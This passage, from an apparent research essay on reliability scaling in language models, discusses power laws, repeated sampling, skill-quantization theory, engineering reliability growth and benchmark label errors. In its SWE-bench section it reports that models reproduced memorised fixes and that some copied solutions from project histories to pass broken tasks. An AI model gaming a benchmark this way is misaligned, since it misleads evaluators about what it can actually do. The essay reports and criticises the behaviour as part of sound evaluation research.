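| 0.13 | about 49 million times | 11.0 | WebQS (factual questions) |
| 0.1 | 10 billion times | 14.3 | none |

Suppose a training run costs $100 million and error falls as a power of compute. If the exponent is 0.3, a model with one more nine of reliability, meaning a tenth of the errors, would cost $215 billion at the same price per operation. If the exponent is 0.1, it would cost a billion billion dollars, far more than the world economy produces in a year. Error can therefore fall smoothly with compute while the next nine remains unaffordable. Someone who says that scale will never remove the last errors and someone who says that error will keep falling smoothly forever might both expect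 the same error rate in 2035.

Forecasting another nine of reliability also requires a long extrapolation. If the exponent is 0.3, cutting error tenfold takes an increase in compute of more than three orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues tested how far ahead they could forecast the largest Pythia model's performance from smaller models. For success within one or 100 attempts, the forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the largest. OpenAI forecast further ahead with GPT-4, predicting its success on a selection of programming problems from models with about a thousandth of the compute. Even that extrapolation is slightly shorter than the one needed for another nine.

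### Lowering the whole curve

Supporters of the smooth curve reply that developers can add a nine of accuracy, meaning a tenfold cut in errors, through better methods as well as more compute. A fitted curve describes one way of training on one kind of data. A method that reaches the same accuracy with a tenth of the compute has the same effect as ten times more compute with the old method. At an exponent of 0.3, a developer could get the 2,150-fold increase needed for a nine from 50 times more compute and a method 43 times as efficient.

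Training data can make a large difference to accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues trained most of their models on a mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics, and another set on C4, a collection of web text. The C4 models' accuracy on eight general tests still followed the same kind of curve, but they did no better than chance on mathematics and programming. Adding mathematical text to improve mathematics scores falls somewhere between general scaling and repair, because developers choose the data to address a weakness, but one change helps with thousands of problems.

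How developers divide compute between model size and training text can change the exponent. Suppose −log(pass@k) falls with an exponent of 0.6 as the model grows and 0.3 as the training text grows. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that with the best division, the exponent for compute is 1/(1/0.6 + 1/0.3) = 0.2. If a developer instead keeps the ratio of text to model size fixed, the exponent for compute drops to half the smaller of the two, or 0.15. Adding a nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, then takes about 4.6 million times as much compute, rather than 100,000 times as much.

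Model design also matters. Zhao and colleagues compared two families of image models, InternVL and QwenVL, and found that the exponents for image tokens differed by more than a factor of ten. They trace the difference to how each family turns a picture into tokens. As pictures get larger, the number of tokens grows a lot in QwenVL but barely changes in InternVL.

Further training after pretraining can raise a model's accuracy without more pretraining compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates the scores a developer can realistically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. It fits a curve near the top of the scores that fully trained models have achieved at each level of compute, rather than through the average. The gap between an average model's score and that curve roughly measures how much a developer could gain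 from better methods alone.

None of this guarantees that improvements will keep coming fast enough to add another nine. A method that is ten times as efficient adds a number of nines equal to the exponent, so it adds only 0.3 nines if the exponent is 0.3 and 0.1 if it is 0.1. When the exponent is small, a one-off gain in efficiency reduces error only slightly, as extra compute does, unless the new method also makes the curve steeper.

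### How many tasks follow a simple curve

The main objection is that many tasks don't follow a simple curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. When performance was plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, only 18 tasks (39%) closely fitted a straight line. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated erratically, showed no trend, or improved suddenly along an S-shaped curve.

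Details of the experiment could change the result. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in one study and improved steadily in another. The studies differed in the models' design, the wording of the questions and the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues also found that measuring loss on a different collection of text could change which training data seemed better.

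This result undermines the claim that a given task must improve smoothly because loss does. A hospital that wants a model to read prescriptions can't assume that prescriptions belong to the 39%. The result is also a reason to be cautious about the twelve benchmarks of Krajewski and colleagues, which are popular tests and not a random sample of what people use models for.

It is weaker evidence against the smooth curve itself. Lourie and colleagues tested for a straight line against loss, while Krajewski and colleagues fitted a curve against compute. The first test counts tasks with a sudden S-shaped rise as failures, but both the −log(accuracy) formula and the logistic curve produce an S-shape. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss, while the other covered a wider range and did show a trend.

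Weak models can also make a task look irregular, because scores that barely beat guessing move mostly by chance. Krajewski and colleagues left out models less than five points above chance when fitting their formula, and they report that predictions become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs by task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work showing that a simple law in compute can fit accuracy directly once a task is above chance. Irregular behaviour near chance has little bearing on what happens above 90% accuracy. Tasks on which models make more errors as compute grows are a more serious problem for the smooth-curve view.

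The three critics, Lourie, Hu and Cho, also worked on a newer method that predicts accuracy well without assuming any particular curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the records of 144 training runs. It takes as input a model's accuracy during the first 20% of a run, along with the probabilities the model gives to individual pieces of text, and predicts the accuracy for the rest of the run. Its average error across 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves, even though the researchers gave the logistic curves the advantage of knowing the true future loss. The method also worked on families of models not in its training data, including one with a different design.

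So accuracy can be predictable even on tasks where no simple formula fits. But predicting the rest of a run from its first fifth covers only a fivefold increase in compute, far less than a tenfold cut in errors usually requires. An average miss of two percentage points is also large when accuracy is close to 100%. If a method predicts 95% accuracy, give or take two points, the error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 7%, and a developer would not know whether to expect the lower rate or one more than twice as high.

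## How many separate rare failures can add up to a smooth curve

Hundreds of unrelated causes of failure can add up to an error curve that is almost a perfect power law, so a smooth curve doesn't rule out a long tail of rare failures. The simplest example involves no training, only a fixed model that attempts the same problems repeatedly.

### Thousands of attempts at each problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let language models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times and measured pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. Even weak models improved a lot with more attempts. Pythia-160M, one of the smallest Pythia models, solved 0.27% of a sample of MATH problems in one attempt and 57% within 10,000.

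For most of the models and tasks, the results roughly followed this formula:

−log(pass@k) = a × k^(−b)

This formula has the same form as the one Krajewski and colleagues fitted to accuracy, with attempts in place of training compute. So once a model has solved nearly every problem, the share still unsolved falls as a power law in the number of attempts.

This is odd, because no single problem behaves that way. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. If p is 10%, that chance is 35% after 10 attempts and about 0.003% after 100. Each additional nine of reliability takes about 22 more attempts, however many nines the model already has. Karpathy similarly reports that each nine takes a constant amount of work in self-driving. Under a power law, each additional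 nine instead multiplies the number of attempts needed by a constant factor.

### Why the average falls more slowly than any single problem

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the smooth curve by the fact that p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, differs from problem to problem. Pass@k on a whole test depends on the average of (1 − p)^k over all its problems. After k attempts, a model has almost certainly solved any problem with p far above 1/k, and has probably failed every attempt at a problem with p far below 1/k. The share of unsolved problems is therefore close to the share with p below about 1/k, so the shape of the curve depends on how many problems have p that close to zero.

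Suppose that near zero the density of problems (how thickly they are spread over the possible values of p) is C × p^(b−1). Adding up this density from zero to 1/k gives a share proportional to k^(−b). For large k, the exact result is:

average failure = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula follows from substituting z/k for p. For large k, (1 − z/k)^k approaches e^(−z), and the remaining integral is the definition of Γ(b).

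Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse. Under mild technical conditions, if the average follows a power law with exponent b, the density of p near zero must behave like p^(b−1). A power law in attempts therefore requires a supply of very hard problems that thins out at a particular rate. If every problem had the same p, or if none had p below 1%, the average would eventually fall exponentially.

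For example, b is 0.5 if the density is 0.5 × p^(−0.5) for p between 0 and 1. Half the problems then have p above 25%, a tenth have p below 1%, and one in a hundred has p below 0.01%.

| Attempts | Share of problems with p below 1/k | Share still unsolved | Chance of failing every attempt at a problem with p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 66.7% | 99% |
| 100 | 10% | 8.8% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.89% | practically zero |
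| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.089% | practically zero |

After the first row, each nine takes 100 times as many attempts as the one before, and the third column is almost a straight line on logarithmic axes. But different problems account for each nine. About 95% of the problems still unsolved after 100 attempts have p below 2%. By 10,000 attempts, the model has solved nearly all of those except the ones with p below about 0.02%.

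Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on Brown and colleagues' data for seven Pythia models and 128 MATH problems. As attempts increased, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, while the average followed a power law. The measured success rates piled up near zero, as the theorem requires. The power law's exponent, b, rose from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest. Near 100% success, cutting the average failure rate tenfold would take about 140,000 times as many attempts with the smallest model's exponent and about 500 times as many with the largest model's.

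It is less clear why success rates are spread out like this. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately choose problems of varied difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to write about tidy patterns. A company's real workload may therefore have a different tail. Any finite set of problems must eventually deviate from the power law, because in the end only its hardest problem remains.

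Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, independently reached the same law and estimated exponents of about 0.35 from Brown and colleagues' results. Levi also matched the curves well with a quite different assumption, that all problems are equally hard but later attempts increasingly repeat earlier ones. The curve alone can't distinguish the two explanations, but the success rates on individual problems can, because they show that difficulty varies enormously.

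Those success rates also make it possible to forecast with less compute. The usual method calculates pass@k for several values of k and fits a straight line on logarithmic axes. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the success rates of individual problems, taking account of how many the model never solved, and derive the exponent from that. On artificial data with a known exponent, their estimates had about a tenth of the usual method's relative error. The usual method would need 100 to 10,000 times as much compute to match them. The two methods agreed closely on the real mathematics data, where both used every attempt.

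### Spending a fixed number of attempts

*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to spend a limited budget on many problems. The first is to keep attempting one problem until the model solves it, then move to the next. When b is below 1, which the paper describes as the common case for language models, the average number of attempts per problem is infinite, because a few nearly impossible problems use up almost the whole budget. The number of solved problems grows only as the budget to the power b. With b at 0.5, a hundred times the budget solves ten times as many problems.

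The second way is to attempt every problem once, set aside the solved ones, and repeat with the rest. Meir and colleagues prove that no other way of allocating independent attempts does better if nobody knows in advance which problems are hard, because each failure is evidence that a problem is hard. In the example above, a first attempt at a new problem succeeds a third of the time, but after 100 failures on a problem, the next attempt has only about a 0.5% chance.

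Working in rounds can take far fewer attempts. On GSM8K, a small Llama model from Meta solved 81% of the problems in the first round, compared with 34% for the same number of attempts under the first method. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs to fix, working in rounds took 17 to 36 times fewer attempts to solve the same share.

Setting aside solved problems also reduces the number of attempts needed for later nines. With 1,000 problems at the example's success rates, 100 rounds take roughly 17,000 attempts and leave about 88 problems unsolved, while 10,000 rounds take roughly 176,000 attempts and leave about nine. The extra nine multiplies total attempts by about ten instead of 100, because most problems drop out early. But the last few problems still need as many attempts each, and in Meir and colleagues' experiments both methods eventually solved the same share of problems.

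### Skills that a model learns one at a time

The smooth-curve view is mainly about training, whereas repeated attempts leave a model unchanged. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derive a smooth training curve from similar assumptions. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which the model has either learned or not. Larger models learn more quanta, starting with the most useful. The k-th most common quantum is needed with a probability proportional to k^(−(α+1)), which is a power law.

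A model that has learned the first n skills does badly only when it needs a skill it hasn't learned. The combined frequency of the remaining skills is roughly proportional to n^(−α). If α is 1, a model with 10 skills lacks the one it needs in 5.8% of cases, a model with 100 skills in 0.6%, and a model with 1,000 in 0.06%. Each tenfold reduction in these failures therefore takes about ten times as many skills.

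Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so the exponent for model size is α. The exponent for data is smaller, α/(α+1), because a model must see some minimum number of examples of a skill to learn it, and it takes more data to include that many examples of a rarer skill. With α at 1, each nine takes ten times as many parameters or 100 times as much data, depending on which is in short supply. Marcus Hutter had earlier derived a power law for data from an even simpler learner, which gets a case right after seeing it once.

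Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism by training small neural networks on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular digits of a 100-digit string of zeros and ones was odd or even, with a different set of three digits for each subtask. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law, so some came up far more often than others. Loss on any one subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, but the average loss over all 500 fell along a smooth power law.

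The evidence from real language models is weaker. When Michaud and colleagues tracked individual predictions across Pythia models of different sizes, most improved gradually rather than abruptly at one size. This fits the theory only if most predictions draw on several skills. Michaud and colleagues say their "riskiest assumption" is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, and they grant that a gradual process might be the simpler explanation.

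"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" sorted 10,000 of a small model's predictions into groups that seemed to use the same internal machinery. When the groups were ranked from largest to smallest, their sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24 on logarithmic axes, while the theory predicts −1.08. The paper puts the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory but only weak evidence for it.

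*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts the exponent for model size but usually underestimates the one for the number of training steps, so real models tend to improve faster during training than the theory predicts. The paper proposes an alternative that accounts for how some training methods speed up learning. In this version, the time to learn the n-th skill grows only in proportion to n, so rare skills need not take as long to learn as their rarity suggests.

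### Faults that engineers repair one at a time

Engineers had found a power law in the reliability of machines decades earlier. In 1964 J. T. Duane studied test results for complex aircraft accessories that engineers were improving as they tested them. *Duane plots*, from the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains his method. He divided the total test time by the number of failures so far to get the average time between failures, then plotted this average against test time on logarithmic axes. The points fell close to a straight line.

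In NIST's example, a system under improvement fails eight times in 1,500 hours of testing. The average time between failures rises from 33 hours at the first failure to 187 hours at the eighth, and plotted against total test time on log-log axes it has a fitted slope of 0.437. NIST reports that nearly all such programmes, in many industries, have slopes between 0.3 and 0.6. A tenfold cut in the failure rate takes about 46 times as much testing at a slope of 0.6 and about 2,150 times as much at 0.3. Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system give a slope of about 0.53.

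In these cases, the improvement certainly came from separate repairs. In a 2015 report on the reliability of defence systems, the US National Academies describe the real process as a series of steps in which engineers find a fault, redesign the part and test again. The early steps are usually the largest because common faults show up first. The straight line smooths out these steps. The US Department of Defense also uses a newer method that starts from a large number of independent faults. For equipment that works only once, such as a missile, it is convenient to draw each fault's probability of causing a failure from a Beta distribution, the same family as the density in the example above.

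The slope also depends on who does the repairs. NIST associates 0.3 with inexperienced teams or poorly understood faults, and 0.6 with the best current practice. The line may not continue when conditions change. The National Academies describe a system that engineers test and repair at low temperatures. If the engineers then test it in heat, its reliability may fall, even though it has fewer faults than before.

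### What the shape of the curve leaves open

A smooth curve therefore can't rule out a long tail of rare errors. Duane's machines had many separate faults, and their failure rates still followed straight lines on logarithmic axes. A steady decline in a model's errors shows that progress is regular, but the errors may still have hundreds of unrelated causes.

The same examples show that the long-tail argument's conclusion, that progress must slow to the pace of individual repairs, doesn't follow from its premises. All of those premises hold in the quantization model, yet its loss keeps falling without anyone looking for particular failures, because more training text contains more examples of rare cases. The conclusion does hold for Duane's machines, where a fault stays in the design until an engineer removes it. Either process can produce a power law, so finding one doesn't show whether the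 next nine will come from general scaling or from case-by-case repair.

A power law in training does not prove that there is a long tail either. Michaud and colleagues cite other theories that predict a power law without separate skills, including one in which the exponent depends on the number of dimensions of the data. In repeated sampling, by contrast, researchers know how the attempts combine, so Schaeffer and colleagues could prove that the hard problems must exist. To show the same for training, researchers would have to examine the individual failures and find out which ones disappear together.

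Forecasts of the next nine also depend on a part of the tail that nobody has measured. Ten thousand attempts at each problem provide much information about problems with p above 0.01% but very little about harder ones. In the worked example, the nine after those attempts depends almost entirely on problems with p between roughly 0.0001% and 0.01%. Extending the straight line assumes that these problems thin out at the same rate as the easier ones. If there are more of them than the line assumes, progress will slow, and the first 10,000 attempts may give little warning.

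### When more attempts do not help

Repeated attempts improve reliability only if something can recognise a correct answer. Formal proofs and many programs can be checked automatically, but answers to ordinary mathematics problems cannot. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct worked on MATH problems, Brown and colleagues found that the share with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. But a user needs a single answer, and when Brown and colleagues chose one by majority vote or with a reward model (a second model that scores answers), the best result rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range.

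Voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose the right answer to a problem comes up in 30% of attempts, one particular wrong answer in 40%, and the rest are scattered. A vote over 1,000 attempts will almost always pick the wrong answer, even though a single attempt is right 30% of the time. If the two percentages were swapped, the vote would almost always be right. Voting therefore removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but makes an error nearly permanent when the same wrong answer comes up most often. As the number of votes grows, the error rate approaches the share of problems whose most common answer is wrong.

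A better judge might do more. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to GSM8K problems that had reached the expected answer and found sound reasoning in more than 90% of them. Few were lucky guesses, so a method that could check the reasoning would have evidence to use. Meir and colleagues show that working in rounds remains the best use of independent attempts even with an unreliable checker, provided that its rates of rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones add up to less than 100%.

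If p is zero, more attempts won't help. In Brown and colleagues' tests, no Pythia model solved any problem in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. The researchers suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. These failures don't prove that p is zero, since a model with a 0.01% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail all 10,000 attempts 37% of the time. But a developer would probably gain more from training the model on code than from making another 10,000 attempts.

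However many attempts are made, the unsolved share can't fall below the share of problems that are impossible. If 0.5% of the problems in the worked example were impossible, 9.3% would remain unsolved after 100 attempts instead of 8.8%.

Some apparent failures are errors in the test. Llama-3-70B-Instruct made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 GSM8K problems and solved all but one, which had a wrong answer key.

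## How much of the remaining error belongs to the test

A score that stalls at 95% may mean the model has stopped improving, or that one question in twenty is faulty. Suppose 5% of a test's questions have wrong answer keys, and a model is marked wrong on all of them. If the model's error rate on the sound questions falls from 10% to 1%, its score rises from 85.5% to about 94%. If the error rate then falls from 1% to 0.1%, another tenfold drop, the score rises by less than a point, to 94.9%.

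Computer vision researchers were the first to run into the problem of errors in the test itself. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, was their main test for about a decade. In 2020 Lucas Beyer and colleagues asked people to reassess its labels, and in 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues found label errors in several popular test sets, including about 6% of the ImageNet labels. In 2022 Vijay Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed every remaining mistake by a few top models on a version of ImageNet that accepts several labels per picture. Nearly half turned out not to be mistakes, but about 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer.

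### Cleaning fifteen saturated tests

Vendrow and colleagues did similar work for language models in early 2025. They took fifteen saturated benchmarks, sampling a few hundred questions from the larger ones, and gave every question to several leading models. They read each question that at least one model had apparently got wrong. If only the answer key was wrong, they corrected it. They removed questions that contradicted themselves, had several reasonable answers or left out something essential. One GSM8K problem, for example, starts with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty. They call the cleaned tests platinum benchmarks.

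In total they removed 662 of 3,662 questions, more than half of them from a test about photographs. The table shows seven of the other tests.

| Test | Questions checked | Questions removed | Share of models' errors due to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 250 | 66 | 91% |
| HotPotQA (reading) | 250 | 86 | 82% |
| DROP (reading) | 250 | 41 | 77% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 300 | 27 | 77% |
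| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 26 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 10% |
| MMLU (high-school mathematics) | 270 | 2 | 5% |

Faulty questions accounted for most of the errors on some benchmarks and hardly any on others. There may be more faulty questions than the method found, because it misses any on which every model's answer matched the key.

Models also lose marks on only some of the faulty questions. Almost 9% of the 300 sampled GSM8K questions were faulty, but the average model made only about ten errors on the whole sample, about five of them on faulty questions. So models gave the expected answer to roughly four in five of the faulty questions, perhaps because they guessed what the writer meant or had seen the answers in training. A test's error floor can therefore be lower than its share of faulty questions.

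The models still made real mistakes on the cleaned tests. The best performer, OpenAI's o1 at its high setting, made none on ten of the fifteen tests but got 5 of 195 Winograd questions wrong. Every model failed at least three of those. One question describes someone stirring coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asks what got full of ink. Most of the models chose the pen instead of the coffee.

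After the faulty questions were removed, some of the remaining errors had shared causes. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up after a division that left no remainder. It worked out that 4,422 children fill exactly 737 six-seat buses and then answered 738. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time.

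These models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their error counts are weak evidence about current models. But the cleaned questions are still in use. *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026) scores models on a cleaned version of the full GSM8K test, which keeps 1,209 of the original 1,319 problems.

### Physics questions that current models seemed to fail

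Faulty questions can also make a model look much further from perfect than it is. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to check six physics benchmarks on which leading models had seemed weak. For the three drawn from public exercises and exams, the physicists examined 152 apparent failures by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and attributed four to the model and the rest to bad questions or grading. In one case, the automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

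Some of the corrected scores overstate the models' accuracy. On four of the six tests, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt and removed the flawed ones, so any flawed question the model happened to get right stayed in. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, the number of questions fell from 202 to 116 and the model's accuracy rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing 86 questions that the model always fails would by itself raise its accuracy from 47.3% to about 82%.

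The other two tests are better evidence, because the physicists repaired questions where they could. On CMT-Benchmark, which covers the physics of solids and liquids, they kept 49 of 50 questions and repaired 29 of those, and GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. On CritPt, a set of research-level problems, its accuracy rose from 32.3% on 70 problems to 87.5% on the 54 that the physicists checked and kept. Most of that rise came from grading against the physicists' own solutions, since the model had already reached 82.6% before they repaired any wording. But the model still failed about one attempt in eight on both corrected tests, so some of the errors were its own.

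### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can have both faulty tests, which lower scores, and leaked answers, which raise them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real Python projects. A model reads a bug report and changes the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes hidden tests. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had released this version of the benchmark in 2024, stopped reporting results on it.

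OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one test requires a function called get_annotation, which is not in the bug report, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the report, and 5.1% had other serious faults.

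Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If models failed all of them, the highest score would be 83.6%, only slightly above the point where progress had slowed. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't clearly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. A further rise in the score could therefore come from memory instead of skill.

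OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI reports that leading models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review flagged 200 of the tasks as broken, and human engineers identified 249. A model that passes 80.3% of the tasks must have passed at least 105 of those 249, so models can pass broken tasks. According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of results for the older benchmark, is now labeled "Flawed".

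### Three kinds of floor

Correcting the answer key removes only one kind of limit on how low the measured error rate can go. Some questions still have no single right answer, and some inputs still lack the information needed to answer correctly.

| Cause of the floor | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key or grader | A grader rejects an equivalent formula | Correcting the key or the grader |
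| No single right answer | Experts disagree about which dictionary sense a word has | Accepting several answers or asking a coarser question |
| Missing information | A photograph doesn't show whether a baby is wearing socks | A better photograph, or accepting "can't tell" |

A single test can have more than one of these. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) examines the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, such as whether "bank" means the side of a river or a place that holds money. For years the best specialised systems scored between 79% and 83%, and researchers treated this as a limit of the systems. Philippov and colleagues asked three professional dictionary editors to review suspicious items, then changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. The best current language models score about 95% on the revised test.

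Wrong labels in the training data had also held back the older systems, so some of their plateau was real error. Philippov and colleagues used leading models to relabel the text those systems train on, then retrained three of them without changing their design. All three gained several points on tests that had not been relabelled.

Ambiguity accounts for part of the remaining 5% of errors. On the hard items, the three editors' agreement was only 0.537, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Merging closely related senses raised both the editors' agreement and the models' accuracy. A top model did about as well as the editors with the merged senses but worse with the finer ones, so ambiguity doesn't explain all of its errors.

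### Testing the formal version

In symbols, the reliability ceiling that Majumdar defines is:

ceiling = 1 − H(Y|X) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before seeing the input, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. Suppose a test has yes-or-no questions, yes and no are each correct half the time overall, and every input makes one answer 95% likely. H(Y) is then 1 bit and H(Y|X) is 0.286 bits, so the ceiling is about 71%, while the best possible accuracy is 95%. Majumdar also proves that extra context can raise the ceiling by at most the part of the shortfall that comes from missing information.

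The proof is sound given its assumptions, but they matter a good deal when we apply it to the last few percent. One assumption is that somebody has already decided which outputs count as the same. Many different programs can meet one specification, so if Y is the exact text of the program, the ceiling for coding is below 100%. Majumdar notes that the ceiling is 100% again if all programs that pass the tests count as equal. The ceiling therefore depends on the grading as much as on the task, as with the two ways of writing the rope tension.

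A second assumption is that the model has no information about the missing context beyond what the input provides. This assumption fits factual questions poorly, though Majumdar lists them among those with missing context. A trained model stores many facts in its parameters, so it can name the capital of France without looking it up. If missing context includes such facts, a larger model that has learned more of them can exceed the supposed ceiling.

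Majumdar acknowledges that no one can observe the ceiling directly, but offers an illustration: scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum, while top scores on saturated mathematics benchmarks are near 100%. That pattern fits the theory, but a bad grader could also hold scores down. In the yes-or-no example, an answer key that is wrong at random 5% of the time would produce the same 71% ceiling as real ambiguity, so someone has to read the questions to tell which is the cause.

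### What a fitted floor measures

Researchers often estimate the error floor without reading any test questions. They fit a power law plus a constant to error rates at different amounts of compute, and take the constant as the floor.

*A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (Ignatov, 2026) shows that the floor from such a fit reflects the assumed shape of the curve. If the real curve bends on logarithmic axes for another reason, the fit can reproduce the bend only by adding a floor.

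Ignatov used simulated curves to show that fitting can produce an error floor even when the true floor is zero. Each curve had 11 points covering roughly a 160-fold range of resources, with a little noise. A shape parameter between 0 and 1 set how much the curve bent, with 1 giving a straight power law. The fitted floor was 1% of the lowest observed error when the parameter was 0.99, 45% when it was 0.6, and 98% when it was 0.05. Across 117 published curves, from fields such as image recognition, materials science and medicine, the median fitted floor was 96% of the lowest error, the same as for a curve with no floor and a shape parameter of 0.1.

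The table below compares two invented curves of error against compute, C. The first is 0.944% + 9.056% × C^(−0.467), which has a floor of 0.944%. The second is e^(−√(5.3 + 5 log₁₀ C)), which has the same form as Ignatov's simulated curves and keeps falling towards zero.

| Compute (start = 1) | Error rate, with floor | Error rate, no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
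| 10,000 | 1.07% | 0.65% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.96% | 0.26% |

Over the first hundredfold increase in compute, the curves never differ by more than about 0.14 percentage points, far too little for a 1,000-question test to detect. A researcher who measured only that range could report an error floor of about 0.94% for a system that has none. At a million times the starting compute, the curve with a floor predicts almost four times as many errors as the curve without one.

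Real data give another reason for doubt. If a fitted floor measured something about the ImageNet pictures, it should be the same whichever resource researchers plot error against. Ignatov fitted ImageNet error against model size and two measures of running time and got floors of 8.5%, 11.2% and 12.4%, with no single value consistent with all three. The floors were also 1.4 to 2.1 times Northcutt and colleagues' estimate of the label errors, so they can't simply be a count of wrong labels.

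This weakens any case for a floor that rests on a fit alone, including the ceilings of about 90% that Krajewski and colleagues fitted for PIQA and HellaSwag. A fitted floor is more useful as an upper limit on the true floor. Ignatov proves that if the gains from extra resources diminish regularly enough, three exact, evenly spaced measurements give the highest floor the curve could have. In the invented example, that limit would be 0.94%.

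This gives little support to the smooth-curve view, however. The second curve has no floor, but it isn't a power law, and each additional nine of accuracy takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy takes about 1,500 times the compute, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes another 200,000 times. Ignatov also shows that no finite set of measurements can distinguish questions that a model will never solve from questions that it would solve with vastly more compute.

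### How many clean questions a nine requires

Settling the matter directly requires measuring very low error rates, which takes many sound questions. A model with error rate p has probability (1 − p)^n of answering n independent questions without a mistake. That probability drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if a model makes no mistakes on n questions, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 3/n.

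A perfect score on the 49 corrected questions of CMT-Benchmark would therefore support a claim that the model's error rate is below about 6%. The same limit would be 1.1% for the 274 clean GSM8K questions in Vendrow and colleagues' sample and 0.25% for the full cleaned GSM8K. For the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, it would be 0.6% even if all of them were sound. To show 99.9% accuracy, a model would have to answer about 3,000 clean questions with no mistakes, or about 4,700 with one. The fifteen platinum benchmarks contain exactly 3,000 questions in total, and the best model of January 2025 got 23 of them wrong.

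A model also needs a true accuracy well above 99.9% to have a good chance of passing such a test. If its true error rate is 0.1%, it will answer all 3,000 questions correctly only 5% of the time. Even at 0.01%, it will make at least one mistake about a quarter of the time. Repeating questions doesn't help much, because asking 750 questions four times each doesn't test the model on the questions that a larger test would have added.

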